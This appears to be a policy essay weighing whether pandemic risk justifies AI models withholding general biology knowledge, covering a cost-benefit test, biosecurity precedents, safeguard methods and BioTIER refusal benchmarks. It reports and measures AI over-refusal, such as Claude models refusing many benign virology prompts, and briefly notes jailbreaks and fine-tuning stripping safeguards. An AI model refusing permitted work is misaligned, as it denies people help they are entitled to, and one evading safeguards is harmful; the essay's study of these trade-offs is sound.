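# Does Pandemic Risk Justify Withholding General Biology Knowledge in AI Models?

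## The argument for withholding biology knowledge, and its terms

Developers of large AI models limit what those models will tell people about virology, toxicology and related parts of biology, mainly because someone could use the help to start a pandemic. The limits also affect students, clinicians and researchers, since much of the biology needed to make a weapon is also the biology of vaccines, infections and drugs. Whether the danger justifies the limits depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse, so it helps to distinguish them before estimating any of them.

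A student might ask a model how a virus evades the immune system. Any immunology textbook covers the subject, which helps explain why people catch influenza more than once. Some of the same knowledge would help a person who wanted a virus that existing vaccines do not stop. The model may answer, decline, or pass the question to a less capable model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does with many virology questions. The student's question is about virology, which Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists among the restricted subjects, but it also comes from someone learning biology, a group to whom Anthropic promises far fewer interruptions in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

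The student wants general biology knowledge, meaning the textbook and ordinary research knowledge of virology, microbiology and related fields that many people use for legitimate purposes. Hazardous detail is the narrow set of information, such as ways to obtain or enhance dangerous pathogens, that mainly helps someone cause mass harm. The case for withholding hazardous detail is easier to make than the case for withholding general knowledge.

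### Terms

Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term comes from arms control, where it refers to civilian technologies that also have military uses (National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, 2004). In biology, beneficial and harmful uses can require exactly the same work. Anthropic's example is that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Because so much of biology is dual-use to some degree, the label alone is not enough to decide what to withhold.

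Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other resources they have, such as libraries, colleagues and search engines. A model can therefore contain a great deal of virology and still give a particular person no uplift. A professor gains nothing from a textbook answer, and a novice who would have found the same explanation through a search saves only a little time.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates expected deaths per year by multiplying the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker by the number of deaths it might cause. In a hypothetical example, if a poisoning has a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing 100 people and an engineered epidemic has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 10 million, the poisoning contributes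 10 expected deaths a year and the epidemic contributes 1,000. Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from very unlikely, very large outcomes, and in this example it makes up 99% of the total.

A pandemic-class event is the release of an agent that spreads from person to person and could kill from tens of thousands to many millions. Such agents dominate estimates of expected harm because their toll does not depend on how much material an attacker can make or scatter. A toxin or a non-transmissible bacterium harms only the people it reaches, and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, call these agents "self-limited". When each patient infects more than one other person on average, an outbreak grows until immunity, changed behaviour or public health measures stop it. Even a modest fatality rate then produces an enormous number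 of deaths. The 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5%, according to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts whose top concern was biology capable of unleashing pandemics. That ranking reflects how bad the experts think the worst case is and does not measure how much a textbook answer from an AI model contributes to it.

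### The argument as a test

Written out in full, the argument for withholding general biology knowledge has five premises:

1. Unrestricted help from AI models would add to the yearly expected harm from biological misuse, mostly through pandemic-class events.
2. General biology knowledge, and not only hazardous detail, accounts for a meaningful share of that added harm.
3. People whom a model refuses could not get the same help elsewhere.
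4. The limit stops a meaningful share of the remaining misuse.
5. The harm that the limit prevents is greater than the cost it imposes on everyone else.

If all five hold, the developer should withhold the knowledge. Each premise has a quantity behind it, and together the quantities give a test:

**Withhold if H × g × u × e > C**

| Factor | What it measures | What would make it small |
|---|---|---|
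| H | Yearly harm that unrestricted AI help would add | Few people attempt an attack, or attempts fail for reasons that AI help does not change |
| g | Share of H due to the knowledge in question | Would-be attackers lack skills, materials or hazardous detail rather than textbook facts |
| u | Share of that harm for which the knowledge is not obtainable elsewhere | Books, search engines or other models give the same help |
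| e | Share of the remaining misuse that the limit stops | Users find ways round the safeguard |
| C | Yearly cost to everyone else | The limit blocks few legitimate requests, or good substitutes exist |

The factors g, u and e run from 0 to 1, and they multiply because each applies to what remains after the previous one. In another invented example, if H is 1,000 deaths a year, g is 0.1, u is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the limit prevents 10 expected deaths a year, one hundredth of H. Comparing C with H requires a common unit, so delayed treatments, slower research and lost study time have to be converted into deaths, or both sides into money.

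*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) describes biological risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and compares it with a second list in which the same attackers also have AI. H is the expected harm on the second list minus the expected harm on the first, so it excludes attacks that would have happened with the same result without AI. Walsh thought it reasonable to assume that chatbots raised some of the probabilities, but nobody knew by how much, so a risk manager could not judge whether the increase was acceptable.

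The factor g concerns what a would-be attacker is missing, and u concerns whether a refusal leaves them without it. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which a piece of information adds less hazard when more of the other pieces are unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover, which may be a practical skill rather than a fact, adds the most. Lowering g because attackers lack laboratory skill and lowering u because libraries hold the facts are separate adjustments, but lowering both because of the libraries would count the same point twice.

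Tail risk affects only H in the test. A worse or more likely worst case raises H but doesn't change g, u or e, so describing how terrible a pandemic would be supports only the first premise. If someone the model refuses can read an equally useful explanation in a library, u is zero for that explanation and so is the whole product, whether the imagined pandemic kills fifty thousand people or a billion. A g or u close enough to zero defeats the argument however bad the worst case is, but how close it must be depends on H, since a tenfold larger H makes up for a tenfold smaller g. Anyone who relies on a small factor therefore has to show that it is small enough.

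Anthropic's stated reasons are that its assessments found Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", and that misuse could be catastrophic. These claims are evidence about H, and about u for the most advanced help the model can give. They concern the whole model, including its performance on complex tasks where it outperforms experts. They could all be true even if answering the student's question added nothing to anyone's chance of causing an outbreak.

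### Precedents

Biologists argued about dangerous knowledge long before chatbots existed. In the United States, the National Research Council's 2004 Fink report, named after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink, set the terms of the debate. The committee proposed that expert panels review seven classes of experiment before scientists carry them out, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. For publication, it preferred self-governance by scientists and journals. It also upheld a 1985 policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and formally classifying the exceptions. The committee refused to endorse a middle category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It reasoned that such categories are bound to be vague, and that the danger of frightening scientists away from biodefence research was "at present significantly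 greater" than the danger of publishing something harmful by accident.

The National Academies committee acknowledged that its scheme of flagging worrying experiments would not stop a determined individual. It also acknowledged that American limits would give little protection unless other countries adopted them, because the techniques and expertise had already spread across the world. In the terms of the test, the committee thought a broad restriction on knowledge would have a high C and low u and e. Those judgements were about journal articles in 2004 and do not automatically apply to AI models. US policy has since followed the committee's preference for examining particular experiments rather than closing off whole subjects.

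The committee also proposed an advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board took up its most controversial case in 2011. Teams under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The teams had submitted their manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on dual-use grounds after submission.

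The board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish only after removing the information needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board did not think the benefits for vaccines and surveillance justified the security risk. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, certain authorised researchers would still have received the full details. This was an early form of verified access, in which vetted people get information that the public does not. In January 2012 a group of 39 influenza researchers paused this type of work, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. In March the board reversed its advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that it voted unanimously for full publication of one revised paper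 and 12 to 6 for the other.

The reversal allowed the papers to be published but did not settle the argument. Opponents of publication held that it would make a malicious actor's task much easier, while supporters held that surveillance teams needed to know which mutations to watch for. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues still called the dispute largely unresolved. Procedures did change. Epstein describes a series of US policies, the latest from 2024, under which officials review the riskiest projects before the government funds them. The episode is a weak precedent for withholding general biology knowledge, because the proposed cuts would have removed details of two specific experiments. The board's definition of dual-use research of concern covered only results that others could "directly" misapply, and a general account of how viruses evade immunity does not closely fit that description.

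While the board was deliberating, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was defining terms for the wider problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop unaided, and an attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that is already public. Attention hazards make u harder to estimate, because an adversary has a vast number of options to search and a pointer to the right published page shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can also point to an idea by marking it as valuable. Bostrom expressly does not compare these harms with the benefits of information, so the typology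 supplies part of the left side of the test but does not help estimate C.

Lewis and colleagues brought the idea into biology and came closer to a rule for decisions. They found no clear line between safe and hazardous information, and they measured hazard by the capacity for harm that information adds "over what is already widely available". Publishing an easy finding adds little risk if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated adversaries, who would rediscover it on their own, but it adds more if they are many unsophisticated ones, who might never get past that step without help. This favours withholding when the worry is about novices, as it often is with chatbots. Lewis and colleagues also think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it, and this too favours withholding.

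Yet one of their own cases shows caution going wrong. In 2013 the discoverers of an apparently new botulinum toxin kept its sequence out of public databases, saying that no antitoxin worked against it. The decision also kept most other groups from working on countermeasures. When other laboratories obtained the strains, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins.

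### How a model differs from a published paper

All of these precedents concern documents. A paper is the same for every reader, who has to find it, understand it and work out what it omits. Lewis and colleagues note that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how of laboratory work, seldom appears in the scientific literature and may be an important barrier to misuse. A model can explain a passage at the level of the person asking, combine it with other sources, and respond when the person returns with a problem. Righetti calls a future system that supplies both detailed protocols and help with failed experiments an "AI Lab Coach", and treats it as a threshold for concern about lone attackers. So u can be well above zero even when every separate fact is public, because the person cannot get the tutoring elsewhere. This argument is strongest for laboratory help and weakest for the student's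 question, which a textbook answers about as well, although a conversation can move from one to the other in small steps.

Developers also have controls that journal editors lack. A published paper reaches everyone at once and nobody can take it back. The same is true of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can let it answer the student's first question and decline a later one that turns to hazardous detail. It can also give a vetted virologist more access than an anonymous user, and change the rules within weeks if they prove too loose or strict. Pannu and colleagues, who want pandemic risks prioritized, nonetheless urge that safeguards for AI in biology "use a scalpel rather than an ax". Since a developer with these controls can refuse when a conversation becomes hazardous, it needs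 a specific reason to refuse from the start.

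## Defining what is withheld, from whom and how

A developer that restricts biology must decide which requests and users to restrict and how. Two companies can both claim to limit virology even though one removed the subject from its model's training text and the other passes some questions to an older model. A student who asks how viruses evade the immune system may get a wrong answer or none under the first policy but still gets a good answer under the second. The policies also differ in how much misuse they stop and how much they hinder legitimate use, so a judgment about one is little help in judging the other.

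Developers enforce limits in four main ways, often in combination. They leave material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with a safety classifier, or have a weaker model answer instead.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model learns biology from its training text, so removing the biology text should keep the model ignorant of the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), which is small compared with commercial models.

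The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms, such as "pathogen", from a blocklist that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Any document with two or more of the terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the text was about the unwanted subjects. For their strictest filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

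On questions about weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on new text), and earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology.

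The finding that filtering did no damage elsewhere does not extend to virology. The main knowledge test covered 53 subjects, none of them biological. A second test covered high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics, because they overlapped too much with the questions the filter was meant to prevent the model from answering. Those questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and one is about which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into cells, which is basic material for gene therapy students. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little. So a developer can apparently remove one area of biology without harming the rest, but whether it can remove only the hazardous part of virology is still unknown.

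Filtered models still answered well when a question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The student could therefore paste in a textbook chapter and ask for an explanation. An attacker could do the same, although someone who already has the right page gains less from the model. Adding a second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could also connect it to a library of the missing material for trusted users only.

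Developers have also used exclusion on models of DNA. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a 2025 model that reads and writes genetic sequences, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. This disadvantages specialists, such as a vaccine researcher who wants predictions about a human virus, but not students, because people don't use genomic models to learn immunology.

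### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, which follows the main training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. The model keeps the knowledge, and the user loses only the answers it declines to give. Because the model's input is the whole conversation, it can refuse one part of a question and answer the rest.

Refusal training is vulnerable because it leaves the withheld material in the model. Research cited by O'Brien and colleagues describes such training as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, which is why a little fine-tuning brings them back. If the model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can't fine-tune it without permission, but they can still look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets past the safeguards. In the test's terms, refusal training has a low e for an open-weight model and a higher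 e for one kept on the developer's servers.

### Safety classifiers and fallback

A safety classifier is separate from the main model, so the developer can change it without retraining that model. Anthropic starts with written rules about what to allow and block, produces training examples that follow them, and trains a small model on those examples. This classifier checks both what users ask and what the main model writes.

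Any such classifier can block a legitimate request or miss a hazardous one. Setting it to trigger more readily reduces the misses but increases the over-refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is mainly about cybersecurity, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. The margin catches hazardous requests that look almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches harmless material. Anthropic's biology classifiers also have a safety margin.

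A request in the margin has a g close to zero, since answering it would add almost nothing to anyone's ability to cause harm. The developer blocks it to raise e for the hazardous requests that resemble it. This denies answers to people with ordinary questions, so anyone defending the margin has to show how much more misuse it stops than a tighter boundary would.

Fallback to another model reduces that burden. When a classifier blocks a biology request to Claude Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, a Claude Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user. For companies that build products on Fable through its programming interface, or API, the default is a block with a reason attached, and the developer has to set up any fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. A student who asks about immune evasion in the Claude app gets an answer from Opus, but may get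 none from another company's biology tutor.

With fallback in place, Anthropic withholds hardly any textbook knowledge, because Opus can also explain topics such as immune evasion. The user loses Fable's greater ability at long and difficult work. Both the harm that fallback prevents and the help that the user loses therefore depend on the gap between the two models. Both are small for a textbook question and potentially large for a research project. The gap may be partly deliberate. Opus 5 was the fallback model by August 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes its relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training.

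### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with most biology and chemistry requests falling back to Opus 4.8. In earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It was "no longer certain" that this was enough, because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with highly risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Without any training for the task, they outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

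The system card distinguishes two threats. One is a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon. Anthropic already had narrow classifiers against this threat and kept them. The other is a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon but lacks an expert with scarce skills. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace such an expert, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It added the broad biology classifiers because it thought the model could probably speed up a capable team.

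A team of that kind already has textbooks and people who understand them. By Lewis and colleagues' reasoning about sophisticated adversaries, a general explanation of virology would help it very little. Anthropic's case therefore supports restricting advanced research help. The restriction reached textbook questions because the classifier could not yet distinguish them reliably enough from advanced requests, and Anthropic chose not to wait until it could. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

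Anthropic also reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all restricted subjects and all kinds of users, including programmers who never mention biology, so it is almost no help in estimating how often microbiologists were blocked.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the launch by arguing that the realistic alternative was to have Opus answer everything. By that comparison, the broad classifier left biologists no worse off, since they kept Opus, and gave everyone else a better model sooner. The argument is good for June, but it became weaker once Anthropic had a more precise classifier, because the realistic alternative was then Fable with a narrower limit. Any estimate of C depends on this baseline, which can change within weeks.

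For most of the second half of June, nobody could use the model, for reasons unrelated to biology. The US government had imposed export controls after a report that researchers had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The main change to the biology limits came on 7 August, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and on biology for education. The classifier continued to cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, so according to Anthropic, professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work.

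Anthropic's August announcement quantifies only one side of the change. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests, but published no figure for hazardous requests missed before or after the change. Outsiders can therefore tell that C fell, but must trust Anthropic that e did not.

Later releases kept the same structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the same biology safeguards as for Fable 5 and the same conclusion about new weapons, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, describes Fable as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser limits. Anthropic also said in November that it had further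 reduced false positives since Fable 5.1. Today's limit therefore covers dual-use research subjects and a margin around them, and is much narrower than the limit of June.

### Drawing the line with BioTIER

"Virology" is the name of a subject, and much of the subject is harmless. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a finer division. Their benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Each prompt had to win consensus approval in three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

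- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the narrow set of highest-risk topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens. The benchmark's designers want developers to remove this material from training data and models to refuse it to almost everyone.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as detailed information on engineering viruses. Models should refuse these prompts from the general public and answer verified scientists.
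- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should answer these for everyone.

The first tier corresponds to hazardous detail and the third to general biology knowledge. The middle tier is harder to classify because many virologists would regard some of its methods as ordinary research knowledge. It resembles the "sensitive but unclassified" category that the National Academies committee refused to endorse, but BioTIER defines it less vaguely, using specific prompts on which several experts had to agree. Marshall and colleagues concede that the classification still involves subjective judgement about where risk begins.

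The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers and recorded whether the model gave the substance of the requested information. Refusal rates for the hazardous prompts (the first two tiers) ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every open-weight model refused less than half of them. The models differed much less on the benign prompts, and most answered more than 98%. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models.

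When the two most over-cautious models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused a benign prompt, its theme was usually close to the boundary with hazardous material. Marshall and colleagues take this to mean that the safeguards are too strict near that boundary but do not restrict biology in general. This is only partly reassuring for the student, because the benchmark's designers describe the prompts near the boundary as benign, high-level or commonly known information about risky topics, which would include a textbook account of how viruses evade immunity. A further analysis found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. So even if the models wrongly refuse only a small share of all biology questions, they may still refuse many in introductory virology.

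The scores also have limitations. Each test used a single English prompt with no jailbreak attempt, and the scores don't measure whether an answer was accurate enough to help anyone. An API block counts as a refusal, so the scores overstate the loss to people whose app offers a fallback. Because 10 of the 24 benign themes were chosen to lie near the boundary, models will refuse a larger share of the benign prompts than of everyday biology questions.

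Safeguards change after a model's release, so SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. The table combines the original results with those in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–July | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 94.9% | 86–89% |
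| GPT-5.5 | May | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 52.3% | Within about 2 points of May |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of May |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |

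### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also rate their models for biological risk and add safeguards, but by mid-2026 neither restricted biology nearly as broadly as Anthropic did. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a label it first applied as a precaution to an earlier product in 2025. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but took precautionary measures anyway.

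These ratings are a poor guide to what a user can get. In July the model with the "High" label refused about half of the hazardous prompts, while the model rated below Google's critical level refused nearly three quarters. Both answered almost every benign prompt, so either would probably have answered the student. Their errors were mostly failures to block hazardous prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's.

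Between May and July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate for hazardous prompts fell by 15 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28 points. In May all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all were blocks at the API, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier. A developer's description of its safeguards at launch can therefore be out of date within two months, and anyone relying on it should look for a recent test.

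### How far the trade-off is forced

Among the 52 models, those that refused hazardous prompts most often also refused benign ones most often. This gives some support to defenders of broad limits, who often treat over-refusal as an unavoidable consequence of safety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded".

The changes over time show where the bound might lie. Grok 4.7 followed the expected pattern, refusing fewer hazardous prompts in November and answering slightly more benign ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, since it refused many more hazardous prompts but answered almost the same share of benign ones. The clearest exception is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. Within a week, the share of benign prompts it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% (about 28 more of the 144), while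 its refusal rate for hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. SecureBio traces the change to fewer blocks at the API, which means Anthropic adjusted the system around the model.

Moving a given classifier's threshold forces a trade-off, but a developer can avoid part of it by building a classifier that better separates general biology requests from hazardous ones. In October, Opus 5.5 refused at least 28 or so prompts whose refusal contributed almost nothing to its score on hazardous prompts. The danger of hazardous detail is therefore not enough to justify blocking general biology knowledge. The developer also has to show that a more precise classifier is unavailable or that the extra blocks prevent some harm.

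The safety margin might stop jailbreaks, which is one of its two purposes, and a test of single, straightforward prompts would not detect the loss of that protection. The November result is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic could answer more benign questions without giving more help to people who openly ask for hazardous detail, but weak evidence about people who disguise their requests.

Refusing the last few percent of hazardous prompts may also mean refusing many more harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of hazardous prompts and answered at least 86% of benign ones. In November, Opus 5.5 refused about 16 more of the 398 hazardous prompts and over 40 more of the 144 benign ones. The two are different models, and a more capable one may need stricter limits because its answers are more useful to an attacker. But if the comparison is roughly right, Anthropic was refusing two to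 three additional harmless questions for each additional hazardous one. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm an answer to one of those 16 prompts could do.

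## Estimating the deaths that pandemic-class misuse could cause

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so we cannot use past attacks to estimate H, the yearly harm that unrestricted AI help would add. We cannot calculate H directly from AI test scores either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats the links between a model's abilities and the resulting risk as too complex for a direct formula and uses expert judgement instead, as the nuclear power industry does.

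Righetti's 2025 model, published by the research organisation GovAI, breaks an attack into stages, estimates each one and multiplies the results. It covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. "Lone" includes groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years from an agent that spreads between people. Righetti chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill as many people. Lone attackers are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their chances of success the most.

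### The six parameters

The model's formula is a product of six parameters:

**Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

The first four take different values for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. These are the central values without AI help:

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
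|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
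| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

A × L × O is the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by R gives the yearly chance that one of them does, multiplying that by E gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that by D gives the expected deaths per year.

The evidence is best for A. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplied that by 16 years, a figure that discounts older graduates whose skills are out of date, then by the roughly 60% who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is a little under 100,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

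Experts disagree most openly about L. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Righetti found no public experiment that settled this. The estimate therefore combines a survey of forecasters, error rates from other technical work such as surgery, and an earlier expert panel, which put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people.

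L depends heavily on persistence. Based on past plots and the survey, Righetti assumed that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, so only 16% of those willing to spend a month would spend six. Yet in the survey answers, about 85% of the STEM graduates' overall chance of success came from people who kept going for at least six months. An AI model that shortens a year's work to eleven months would therefore make little difference. To raise L substantially, it would have to let people who give up after three to six months succeed before they quit.

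O covers the obstacles outside an ideal laboratory, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the agent. Righetti looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed, including high-value heists and plots against US presidents. In one database of terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded, but only 21% of attempts by individuals seeking biological agents did. The model uses higher success rates than these figures suggest for the average novice, because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.

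The summary tables in Righetti's work appear to mislabel O, describing its values as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". On that reading, the obstacles would stop two thirds of the biologists but only a quarter to a third of the novices, the opposite of what the text argues. The detailed table for O presents nearly the same numbers, but as success rates, and its counts fit only that reading, since 22,000 of the 33,000 biologists who succeed in the laboratory remain after this stage. The text and the table also differ on the success rate for novices (50% and 26%, respectively), a smaller discrepancy that is harder to resolve. Using 50% would nearly double the contribution of everyone without a biology doctorate.

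R is the share of people who would put at least a month's effort into making a virus as a weapon. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence for it. In case studies of people who pursued biological agents, about two people in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year. Publicly listed plots to assassinate US presidents gave about 0.1 per million people, which Righetti used as a rough guide to all attempts at epidemic terrorism. The forecasters' answers were mostly much higher, and Righetti gave them less weight, suspecting that some people had misread the question.

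E is the product of a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, rounded to about 20% in the model. This estimate draws heavily on private conversations, and Righetti left out much of the reasoning because publishing it could be hazardous. Outsiders therefore cannot check E as they can check A.

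The estimate of D uses records of natural epidemics since 1600 because there is no such record of deliberate ones. An attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, but would also be trying to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Righetti rates the available evidence as high for A and D, medium for O, and low for L, R and E.

### What the model predicts

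The ranges in this table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover 90% of the simulated results.

| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| AI coaches laboratory and operational work | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| AI also helps discover viruses | 1.3% (0.17–15%) | About 50,000 (3,000–984,000) |

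Multiplying single values for the parameters does not reproduce these figures. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the model's figure is 2,000. Righetti gave each parameter a range and ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing one value from every range. The headline figures are medians, so half the simulations gave more deaths and half gave fewer. The 2.5 million is close to an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. If D follows the skewed (lognormal) curve that the model assumes, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million, its median is 1 million. Averages of the simulated deaths would be higher than the medians for the same reason.

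The middle scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is that, in a controlled trial, AI help enables an extra 10 percentage points of STEM graduates to make a virus within three months. The second is that it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti then raised L from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else, but kept O the same, assuming that the AI's operational help roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the people who now get past the laboratory stage.

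In the scenario, AI help raises the number of people able to carry out an attack from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. On the table's central values, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the attack probability without AI help and about a fifth with it, while STEM graduates' share rises from about a fifth to 60%. Most of today's risk therefore comes from people who don't need a chatbot to explain virology. AI adds risk mainly by teaching laboratory skills to people who lack them, and the scenario involves detailed protocols and troubleshooting, which go well beyond textbook explanation.

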